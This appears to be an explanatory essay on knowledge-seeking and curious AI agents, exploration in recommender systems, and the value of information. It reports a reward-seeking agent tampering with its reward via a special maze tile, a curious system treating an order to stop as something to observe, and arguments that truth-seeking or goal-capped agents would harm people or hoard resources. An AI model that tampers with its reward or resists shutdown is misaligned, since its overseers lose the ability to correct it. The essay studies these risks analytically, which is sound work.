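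A user who wanted reward would also have asked the agents to stay on the random tile. In these runs, both entropy-seeking agents earned more reward than an agent designed to seek it. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly and thought a bug in the planning code was possible but implausible, so the size of the difference is unreliable. In any case, the entropy-seeking agents were lucky, like the curious agent in Bank Heist, because they would have stayed on the tile even if it had given no reward.

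The information-seeking agent was not lucky in this way. In one run where every tile was unknown, it first reached the dispenser at step 72, then moved on because it had not yet explored several other tiles. By step 200 it had long since visited every tile it could reach, but it still had a reason to keep exploring, because under its model it could never be certain that a tile was empty. After n visits to an empty tile, the agent believes the tile is empty with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 2/3 after one visit and 9/10 after eight.

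The uncapped entropy-seeking agent explored least when every tile was unknown. Aslanides attributes this to its unlimited reward for rare events, which can lead the planner to pursue extremely unlikely outcomes. All of these agents were tested in tiny mazes with imperfect planners, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger systems, but the best explorer of the three was also the one that walked away from the reward.

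### Twenty bits at any price

The agent that wandered at random had reached a limit on how much it could learn. Write H₀ for an agent's entropy at the start, H₁ for its entropy after one step, and so on. The gains from n steps add up to:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

The terms in the middle cancel. The entropy of a list of hypotheses cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀, the entropy of the prior. Leike credits Lattimore with a similar result for agents that plan infinitely far ahead. If their prior has finite entropy, the total information they expect to gain is also finite.

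Suppose an agent starts with 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses, a little over a million. Its entropy is 20 bits, so it can gain at most that much information, however long it runs. If it instead received a constant bonus for each new source, its total reward could grow without limit.

The ceiling protects a user if the agent also receives task reward. With a weight of 0.1 per bit, all the learning in its world is worth at most 2, so the agent never gives up more than 2 units of expected task reward to learn. If the highest expected task reward for writing a report is 10, the agent will choose a plan with an expected task reward of at least 8.

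A knowledge-seeking agent has no task reward to give up. Suppose it has twenty yes-or-no questions, and each answer halves the number of hypotheses. It can answer nineteen by reading documents, but it can answer the last only by taking apart the user's one working machine. It takes the machine apart, because 20 bits is more than 19. Limiting the total gain to 20 bits doesn't prevent this, because the objective doesn't count the loss of the machine. Even a one-in-a-million chance of answering the last question, worth a millionth of a bit, would be enough.

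The agent still isn't helpful once it has all 20 bits. Like the agent wandering in the maze, it is then indifferent between writing the user's report, deleting it and doing nothing.

Before that point, an information-seeking assistant would write the supplier report only if that were the most informative action available, for example because it would learn how the user responds. It might learn more by watching what the user does when no report arrives.

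The bound can also fail, because a prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite entropy. The same happens when an agent has to learn a continuous quantity, such as the exact probability that a dispenser gives a reward. Each doubling of the number of observations then adds about half a bit of information, without limit. The gains slow down, but an agent with no other source of value has no reason to stop collecting them.

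### An agent with no reward to tamper with

Aslanides lists several reasons to study these agents apart from their usefulness. They are pure explorers, so they show what good exploration looks like without a task. They never have to choose between learning and using what they know. They also do not depend on an arbitrary reward signal, because knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the hypotheses and the prior.

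Independence from a reward signal matters for safety because an agent that seeks reward may find an easier way to get it than doing its task. Aslanides demonstrated this with a reward-seeking agent in a maze that contained an unusual tile. Stepping on the tile altered the agent so that everything it observed carried the maximum reward. The agent searched for the reward dispenser as usual until the tile came within its planning range, then headed straight for the tile. Afterwards it did nothing useful, because every action now gave the maximum reward.

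Mark Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that a knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to deceive itself in this way. The definition of information gain suggests why. An agent that replaced its view of the world with a picture of its own choosing would already know what the picture showed, so looking at it would rule out no hypotheses and earn no reward. An entropy-seeking agent is less safe, because it could feed itself random pictures and keep earning reward for surprise forever.

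This argument holds for an idealised agent whose beliefs lie outside the environment, so that its actions can change them only through what it observes. On a real computer, a program calculates the learning reward and stores it as a number. A system that came to pursue that number could raise it without learning anything, by interfering with the program.

Although a user's feedback can corrupt an agent's behaviour, it is also how the user tells the agent what to do, and removing the reward signal takes that away. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. They therefore extend AIXI to a wide class of other goals, prove that optimal behaviour exists for them, and mention Orseau's agents as a particularly interesting example. But they suggest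 that alignment may need a goal that users can specify, and a pure knowledge-seeker's goal is already fixed and does not include any user's wishes.

### The "maximally curious" AI

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan for his new AI company, xAI. Scott Alexander (2023) quotes the proposal and argues against it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. Musk wanted a system that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He expected it to favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a system because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

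Musk also worried about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a system to be good makes it easy to flip into the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for this. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and in Alexander's experience it refuses to. If the effect were real, a system trained to be curious could presumably flip too and come to prefer boring things.

Orseau's theory supports a more precise argument for Musk's plan than Musk gave. People are hard to predict, so an information-seeking agent could learn a great deal from them. Much of that information exists nowhere else, and an agent that killed them would destroy it before learning it. The agent would not prefer static to people, because it would learn nothing from static. It would also have reason to keep people alive if it did not yet know which questions about them were worth asking. Alexander,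 who values curiosity and dislikes the idea of programming one culture's morality into AI, finds the plan appealing in principle.

Being interesting to a scientist offers little protection. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. A curious system might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Scientists also lose interest once they have their answer. They have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, including tests of how long rats struggle before they drown. This fits the mathematics of information gain, in which an agent gets no reward for watching what it can already predict.

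Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it, since a powerful system might instead dissect some people, scan the rest and run simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths, and the land and energy they use could run laboratories instead.

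They give no calculation, but a simple one shows what the claim depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 bits to learn about people. Watching them live freely yields 1 bit a day. Invasive experiments yield 10 bits a day but destroy a tenth of the information, so the agent can collect only 900 bits. An agent that values later information as much as earlier information will watch, because it learns more in total. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, watching is worth about 632 bits and experimenting about 861, so the agent experiments. If the experiments destroyed no information, even an agent that doesn't discount later information would have no reason to prefer watching.

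Musk's argument therefore works only for a patient agent, and only while harming people would deprive it of information it could not get another way. Neither condition depends on people's welfare. Better scanners and simulations would make the second condition less likely to hold, so people would have less protection as the system became more capable. The disasters that Alexander and Yudkowsky and Soares describe are predictions about systems that do not exist, but the gap they identify in the plan is already visible in the objective.

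Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious system. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities or sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. The system might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would be the easiest to know completely. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because new people would complicate matters. Or it might value complexity and prefer random noise to people.

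Some of these examples would not apply to an ideal information-seeking agent. It would ignore noise, and it would usually learn less if it emptied the solar system, because it could no longer test its hypotheses about what had been there. But the plan's safety would still depend on the exact definition of curiosity, and Alexander argues that developers cannot use reward alone to choose between definitions that produce the same behavior during training. An agent that learned the wrong definition would be a case of the goal misgeneralization described earlier.

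Yudkowsky and Soares say that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth, and they cite xAI's chatbot, Grok, in 2025. Its instructions were not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Elon Musk complained that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and it eventually needed an instruction not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

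These failures show that a developer's stated aim can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence about knowledge-seeking agents. In his 2023 remarks, Musk described what he hoped a curious system would value, but he did not define curiosity or say how to reward it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the remedies in 2025 were changes to Grok's instructions and a plan to train new versions on filtered data. Neither rewards information gain, so Grok's behaviour does not test what such a reward would do.

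Alexander also does not see how a maximally curious system would help with office work, so developers would get less practice with it on ordinary jobs before it became powerful. If they asked it to help make later systems safe, it might be more interested in insects. Alexander would rather have a system that follows orders, because Musk could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to do harm. A system that put curiosity first would treat an order to stop as just another thing to observe.

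## Systems that must keep experimenting

A recommender is a system that chooses which videos, articles or products to show each user. It isn't rewarded for learning, and its operators mostly want clicks, viewing time or satisfied users. It still has to show some people items they may not like, because it has no other way to find out who likes them. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many recommenders keep a single best estimate for each item. If the estimate for a new video is too low, the recommender never shows the video and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

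Designers therefore set aside some traffic for experiments. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao et al., 2025) describes how Google does this. New items compete only with each other for a fixed budget of showings, under a cap on the total cost. A model predicts how many showings each item needs before the main recommender will start recommending it. Items that will probably fail still get some of the budget, in case the model is wrong.

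### The price of random visits

Regret is the total reward a system would have earned by always making the best choice, minus the total it actually earned.

Suppose a news site has two articles for the same slot. Visitors click the first 10% of the time and the second 6%, but the site doesn't know this at the start. On 5% of visits it picks an article at random, and on the rest it shows whichever has done better so far. This is the ε-greedy rule with ε set to 0.05. Once the site has identified the better article, it loses clicks only on the half of the random visits that get the worse one:

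0.05 × 1/2 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.001 clicks per visit

The site loses 1,000 clicks per million visits, and this rate never falls, even after the site has learned which article is better.

The site could instead experiment less as the evidence builds up. Suppose it chooses an article at random on each of the first 5,000 visits, and after that does so at visit t with probability 5,000 ÷ t, which is 50% at visit 10,000 and 0.5% at visit 1,000,000. After the first 5,000 visits, each article has had about 2,500 showings and the gap between their click rates is about five times its standard error, so the article with the higher rate is almost certainly the better one. The site loses about 100 clicks over those visits. By visit T, it has lost about 100 × ln(T ÷ 5,000) more, because a sum of terms in 1/t grows like a logarithm.

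| Visits | Clicks lost, 5% random for ever | Clicks lost, random share falling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 630 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 860 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,090 |

Two standard methods reduce exploration without a schedule. The upper confidence bound method adds a margin for uncertainty to each item's estimated click rate and shows the item with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from the system's current beliefs and shows the item with the highest draw. As Jeon and colleagues note, regret under ε-greedy grows in proportion to the number of visits, while these methods can limit its growth to the square root of that number. The square-root bound covers the worst case, where two items may be almost equally good. When the gap in click rates is fixed, as it is between the two articles, regret under both methods grows logarithmically.

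All this assumes that the set of items stays the same. A video platform receives new uploads all day, so it can stop experimenting with any one video but must keep experimenting with new ones.

### How much traffic a newcomer gets

A method that explores less as it learns can still waste a lot of traffic before it has learned anything. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe this problem at Roblox, a games platform that uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail image for each game. A common default treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a new item. If the best existing thumbnail succeeds 9% of the time, a random draw from that range is higher about 91% of the time. Large systems often update their estimates only every few hours, so the new thumbnail gets roughly nine-tenths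 of the traffic until the next update, however bad it is.

Zhao and colleagues instead choose the starting belief so that a newcomer beats the current best with a set probability, such as 1%. They simulated ten batches of 10,000 showings and, halfway through, introduced a thumbnail that succeeded only 1% of the time, against 9% for the best one. Their method produced 8,798 successes and the default produced 8,034. Giving the bad thumbnail 91% of one batch would lose about 730 successes, nearly all of the difference. But the simulation favours caution because the newcomer was deliberately weak. A probability of 1% would have delayed the discovery of a strong newcomer.

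In a 20-day experiment on the live platform, the new method raised the rate at which players went on to play a game by up to 0.20% and reduced what Roblox calls regretted impressions by 21%. The system it replaced erased its data on all of a game's thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so some of the gain may come from keeping that data.

### What happened to users

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement or a negative one. These tests randomly assign users to the existing recommender or to one that explores. They miss one possible benefit, because once the exploring recommender discovers a good video, the existing one can show it too.

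Su and colleagues, at Google, therefore split both the users and the videos on a short-video platform with billions of users, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. One group had the normal recommender, and the other had some slots reserved for new or little-watched videos. A video no longer qualified for these slots once it had received enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only later responses. With the reserved slots, 119.4% more videos received over 100 such responses within a week. The slots also helped surface future hits, as 53.8% more videos passed 10 million such responses within three months.

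Su and colleagues then tested whether a larger choice of videos matters to users by making the choice smaller. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and with the share of videos hidden. They conclude that exploration benefits users in the long run by enlarging the supply of videos that the recommender can find an audience for. This inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure videos, while exploration mostly adds new ones. Su and colleagues also caution that the gains may level off once the supply is large enough.

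A third experiment measured the effect on users directly. For six weeks, Google used a form of Thompson sampling to rank videos for 0.3% of traffic. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. So exploration doesn't always make the service worse for the users involved, at least when they like fresh videos, as Su and colleagues suggest these users do.

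Researchers at Snap have since found a problem with dividing up the videos. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same recommendation policy in every group and varied only the share of creators whose videos each group could see. Cutting that share from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for exploratory content by 12.3%. Both groups in Google's comparison had fewer videos to choose from, so comparing them is fair, but the difference between them might be larger or smaller on the full platform. Snap's result also supports Google's claim that offering fewer videos makes the service worse, although the effect on the whole feed was only about a tenth as large.

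Better targeting can show users fewer videos they won't enjoy without reducing what the system learns. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) added a filter to Google's exploration system that withholds a new video from users who are unlikely to enjoy it. The filter blocks the video if a user's predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average satisfaction rate. For example, a video that satisfied 30 of its first 100 viewers has an average of about 30% and a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so the filter would block it for anyone whose predicted chance was below about 21%. In a live experiment, the filter cut exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos available for recommendation grew by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

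If exploration makes a service worse for users now and better later, long experiments should show a loss turning into a gain. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that such reversals are rare. Changes to content quality are one exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Because reversals are rare, a platform that promises a later benefit should have to measure it. But their rarity is weak evidence against Google's claim, because a test that divides only the users cannot detect a benefit that both groups share, however long it runs.

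### Who pays and who gains

The person who sees a bad recommendation is often not the one who benefits from what the system learns. Suppose the news site's best article gets clicks from 10% of visitors, and an editor submits a new one that has a one in ten chance of getting 15% and would otherwise get 6%. A visitor who is shown the new article as a test loses 0.031 clicks on average, since 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.031. After the test, the site keeps the new article only if it is better, so each later visit gains 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 clicks on average. The visitor must return seven times before these gains exceed the loss. Regular readers may return that often, but a person who visits only once, during the test, has the loss without the later gains, and readers who first arrive after the test gain without any loss.

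Su and colleagues demonstrated this transfer in an experiment. They trained one model on data from users of an exploring recommender and another on data from users of the normal one, then ran each in a recommender that did no exploring. Over three months, users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage kept growing, so these users benefited from experiments run on other people.

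Exploration also gives new creators an audience, but Zhao and colleagues warn that prolonged testing of a poor thumbnail can cost a game's creator revenue.

The platform's operator collects all the data and decides how to use it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed how users behaved, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. Data that users supply in one experiment can therefore serve a purpose other than that of the experiment.

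A feed shows several items at once, so an experiment can take up only a small part of what the user sees. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a theoretical model to argue that a platform can place risky items beside popular ones and explore a good deal with little short-term loss of engagement. But the right amount of exploration may vary between people. According to *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), designers commonly control exploration with global settings and assume that users benefit from more of it as long as performance does not drop sharply. Under such a setting, a user who has already had enough novelty would keep getting worse recommendations because of the experiments.

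### An agent that must try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. A poor recommendation fits this assumption, since it wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time and the system can do better next time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption and proves that a seemingly modest guarantee of good performance then leads to disaster.

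The guarantee concerns an agent's value, which is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, its value has probability 1 of approaching the best value available from its current position. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the gap between the two values, averaged over time, to approach zero, so it can keep making occasional mistakes forever.

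Both definitions compare the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent that falls into a pit where every action earns nothing counts as optimal from then on. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on regret, which also counts the reward the agent lost by falling in.

The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's real environment, that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may receive the maximum reward many times, but it never receives it almost continuously over most of the future it cares about. If it did, it would have no reason to look for anything better.

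The central step of the proof is a result called the Try Everything lemma. Take a situation that keeps recurring and something the agent could do in it, such as pressing a red button. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent presses the button three times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth press, after which every reward is the maximum for ever. A program could calculate its probabilities too, so the guarantee covers it.
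3. Because the agent never presses the button a fourth time, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment, a fourth press would bring a value of 1 every time the situation recurred. The agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, so the gap never closes.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

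The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the result to plans of any fixed length by adding one step at a time.

Suppose a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, and the opportunity keeps arising. The agent will try the plan again and again. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 1 in 23,000. Over infinitely many attempts, its chance of survival falls to zero.

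The agent can avoid destroying itself only if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable chance to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself. They compare it to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives someone the means to destroy themselves. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the opportunities need only stop arising regularly.

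The theorem covers any event, not just the destruction of the agent. If the event is the permanent loss of a user's files, an agent with this guarantee will either cause the loss eventually or lose the ability to cause it. Even if its reward penalises the loss severely, the agent still has to allow for an environment in which deleting the files leads to perfect rewards.

No deployed system has such a guarantee. Even the news site's fading schedule would not provide it, because an agent that explores at random with probability 1/t can miss features that become visible only at ever longer intervals, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The theorem also does not establish when the disaster would happen. It shows that designers should not ask for eventual optimality in every possible environment if some mistakes are permanent. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could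 fly if he jumped from high enough, and he sensibly never tried, even though he could not rule it out.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, the idealised reward-seeking agent from which the theory of knowledge-seekers developed, would also decline to jump. It has no separate rule that makes it explore. It tries something uncertain only when the expected reward, including the benefit of what it would learn, exceeds that of its best alternative. It is not asymptotically optimal, and the theorem does not apply to it.

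Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the uncertain action giving 0 forever and 1/4 to it giving 1 immediately.

Always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the uncertain action once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of getting a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile.

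Suppose instead that the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action never working. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent always chooses the safe action after that. If the uncertain action starts to work at step 150, the agent will never find out, and it will earn half the available reward from then on.

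An agent that can stop experimenting has to accept that possible loss. How soon AIXI stops depends on its initial beliefs, and its design doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are right about which experiments are dangerous. An agent would jump off a cliff if it gave a high enough probability to a great reward at the bottom.

### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose another agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. At other times it lets the mentor choose the action and learns from the result. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

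They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The probability falls to zero because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it cannot keep gaining substantial amounts of information for ever. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor because it learns to predict what the mentor's behaviour would earn, and would switch to that behaviour if its own earned less. The proofs require that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's true behaviour and that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future. The designers must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster, but the mentor does not have to be good at the task.

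Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid maze with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

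A mentor makes only the exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it can still cause a disaster if it wrongly concludes that an untested action is harmless. Cohen and colleagues think it is better for a mentor to veto dangerous actions, provided the mentor can recognise them. They doubt that a mentor always can, since people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them. In the maze, even safe exploration interrupted the task. The mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found, and Mentee was slow to return because its planning was approximate.

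## Ordinary goals that make information worth gathering without end

An agent can have good reason to keep gathering information even if it isn't rewarded for learning or required to experiment. If its only goal is to get a task right, anything that might raise its chance of success has some value to it. AIXI explores for this reason, and a machine with a much more modest task would too.

Suppose an assistant has to name a company's largest supplier, and it assigns a 70% probability to Acme and 30% to Birch. A correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, so if the assistant answers "Acme" at once, it can expect 7. If it first consults a trade register that is right 90% of the time, and follows it, it can expect 9. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after learning something minus the expected result of deciding now, which here is 2.

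A rumour that is right only 60% of the time has no value here because it can't change the assistant's answer. Even if it points to Birch, the chance of Acme only falls from 70% to 61%. An information-seeking agent would still listen to the rumour, because it reduces uncertainty by about 0.02 bits on average. An agent with an ordinary goal can ignore facts that won't change what it does, so it should lose interest in learning much sooner. Whether it stops altogether depends on what it loses by continuing to learn.

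### Why free evidence never hurts

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Utility measures how well an outcome serves the reasoner's goal, and expected utility is its average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Good had forerunners. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

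The proof compares two options. The agent can act now, or it can learn the answer to some question and then choose from the same acts.

value of acting now = the highest, over all acts, of Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

value of learning first = Σ P(answer) × the highest, over all acts, of Σ P(state | answer) × U(act, state)

1. Take the act that looks best now. The agent could ask the question, ignore the answer and perform this act anyway.
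2. The agent's probabilities after each answer, weighted by the chance of getting that answer, average out to its probabilities now. Asking and ignoring is therefore worth exactly as much as acting now.
3. The agent doesn't have to ignore the answer. After some answers another act may look better, and it can switch. After the rest it keeps to the original act and loses nothing.

Learning first is therefore never worse on average, and it is better if the answer might lead to a better choice. A particular piece of evidence can still mislead. The register is wrong one time in ten, so an assistant that trusts it will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

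The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, both now and after it learns, and that it updates its probabilities correctly on what it observes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence. The theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing it cares about by observing, and that observing does not affect the facts on which success depends.

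In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz rejects the conclusion as a general claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a strange case in which an agent that wants only paperclips faces a predictor that is never wrong. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it expected the agent to hand one back later, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing whether to hand one back, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to keep the prediction hidden. If it sees the prediction, handing one back can only lose it a paperclip, so it refuses. The predictor will have foreseen the refusal and given it nothing. If the prediction stays hidden, the agent treats handing one back as evidence that it received the 100, so it hands one back and finishes with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. The agent does better by staying ignorant because the predictor responds to what the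 agent would do with the knowledge.

A supplier report involves no such predictor. In ordinary work, the assumption most likely to fail is that gathering evidence takes no time or other resources. The danger for a user is an agent that loses nothing by gathering more.

### One more check

Suppose the assistant has finished the report and estimates a 0.999 probability that it is right. One more check would raise this to 0.9999, a gain worth 0.0009 of the task's value. If the assistant's goal has no penalty for time, it makes the check and then looks for another. If the goal deducts 0.001 of the task's value for each check, the assistant delivers the report without checking again.

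The next table starts earlier, at 0.9, and assumes that every check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Fourth | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

All the checks after the second are together worth less than 0.001. Like the 20 bits available to the knowledge-seeking agent, this limits the total, but it doesn't stop an agent that weighs each check against a penalty of zero. Good's theorem doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that a check with no penalty never has negative value.

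Impatience can give an agent a reason to stop checking. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per step, waiting one step loses about 0.0001 of the task's value, so an agent whose checks take one step each makes the third check and skips the fourth. Risk can have the same effect. If rereading a file has a one in ten thousand chance of corrupting it beyond repair, the fourth check does more harm than good even for an agent that loses nothing by waiting. An assistant with a second report to write also loses something by lingering over the first.

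### Counting ten paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that a very capable machine could be dangerous even with a small goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, describes a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making them may be false. Bostrom calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion", meaning that the machine turns most resources into equipment for serving its goal, at people's expense.

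A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would never stop, because its objective is unbounded. Capping the goal at ten removes the reason to make an eleventh, but a machine that maximises expected utility still has a reason to keep counting the ten it made. If exactly ten paperclips are worth 1 and any other number is worth 0, its expected utility is the probability that exactly ten exist. That probability can approach 1 but never reach it, so the machine can always gain a little more from another count.

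Adding a second modest goal helps only while that goal is unfinished. A machine that has to make ten paperclips and ten staples will keep counting both after it has made them.

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to enhance its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. The speed requirement gives less protection after delivery. The agent might deliver the milk promptly and then keep checking that it had, in case it needed to go back to the shop. A deadline works better here. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent learns after the deadline can change whether it succeeded.

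The reading group's notes suggest that short time horizons and goals that need few resources would make large investments less attractive. A commenter objected to the whole picture, arguing that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. Owners probably would notice the bill, but it gives the machine no reason to stop unless the machine's objective includes that cost.

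Bostrom's counting machine is hypothetical, and his prediction assumes that it values any increase in its chance of success, however small. A machine that settled for a good enough chance, which researchers call satisficing, would behave differently. The harm also depends on what the machine can control. An AI office assistant with the same objective would waste computing time and deliver its work late.

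### Knowledge as a means to most ends

The paperclip machine gathers information to serve one particular goal. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that some things are useful for almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list includes survival, resources, technology and cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better can choose better ways to achieve its goals, so agents with very different goals should all have reason to improve themselves.

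Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the reasoning behind Good's theorem to make the argument precise for information. Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly chosen final goals and no bias towards any outcome, and compares its options by the lotteries they make available. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

Before consulting the register, the assistant can name Acme, name Birch or toss a coin between them. Afterwards it can still do all of these, and it can also follow the register, which may give it a lottery it couldn't get before. Free information can only add to what an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if one option offers every lottery available under another and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. It may not, because the additional lotteries may not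 serve its goal. An agent whose goal they do serve may give something up or take a risk to get them.

Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, since a better reasoner learns more from the evidence it already has. But the theorem applies only where one option keeps everything the other offers, and most real choices give something up. Research, for example, takes time that could be spent on something else. Tarsney acknowledges this, and also proves that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

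### Finding out without enjoying it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their book's online supplement, that an agent can want information as a means without being curious. They grant that a mind with no interest in learning would miss things it needed to know, but say it wouldn't have to enjoy discovery to avoid this. It could estimate the value of information and investigate whenever that looked high enough.

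One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise in advance. A curious person might poke at an odd patch of soil for no reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a person's sense of what is worth investigating already reflects which kinds of oddity tended to matter in the past. An AI could learn such patterns explicitly. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort, and revise this policy as it sees what works. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, since students often find the mathematics of lightning dull even though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

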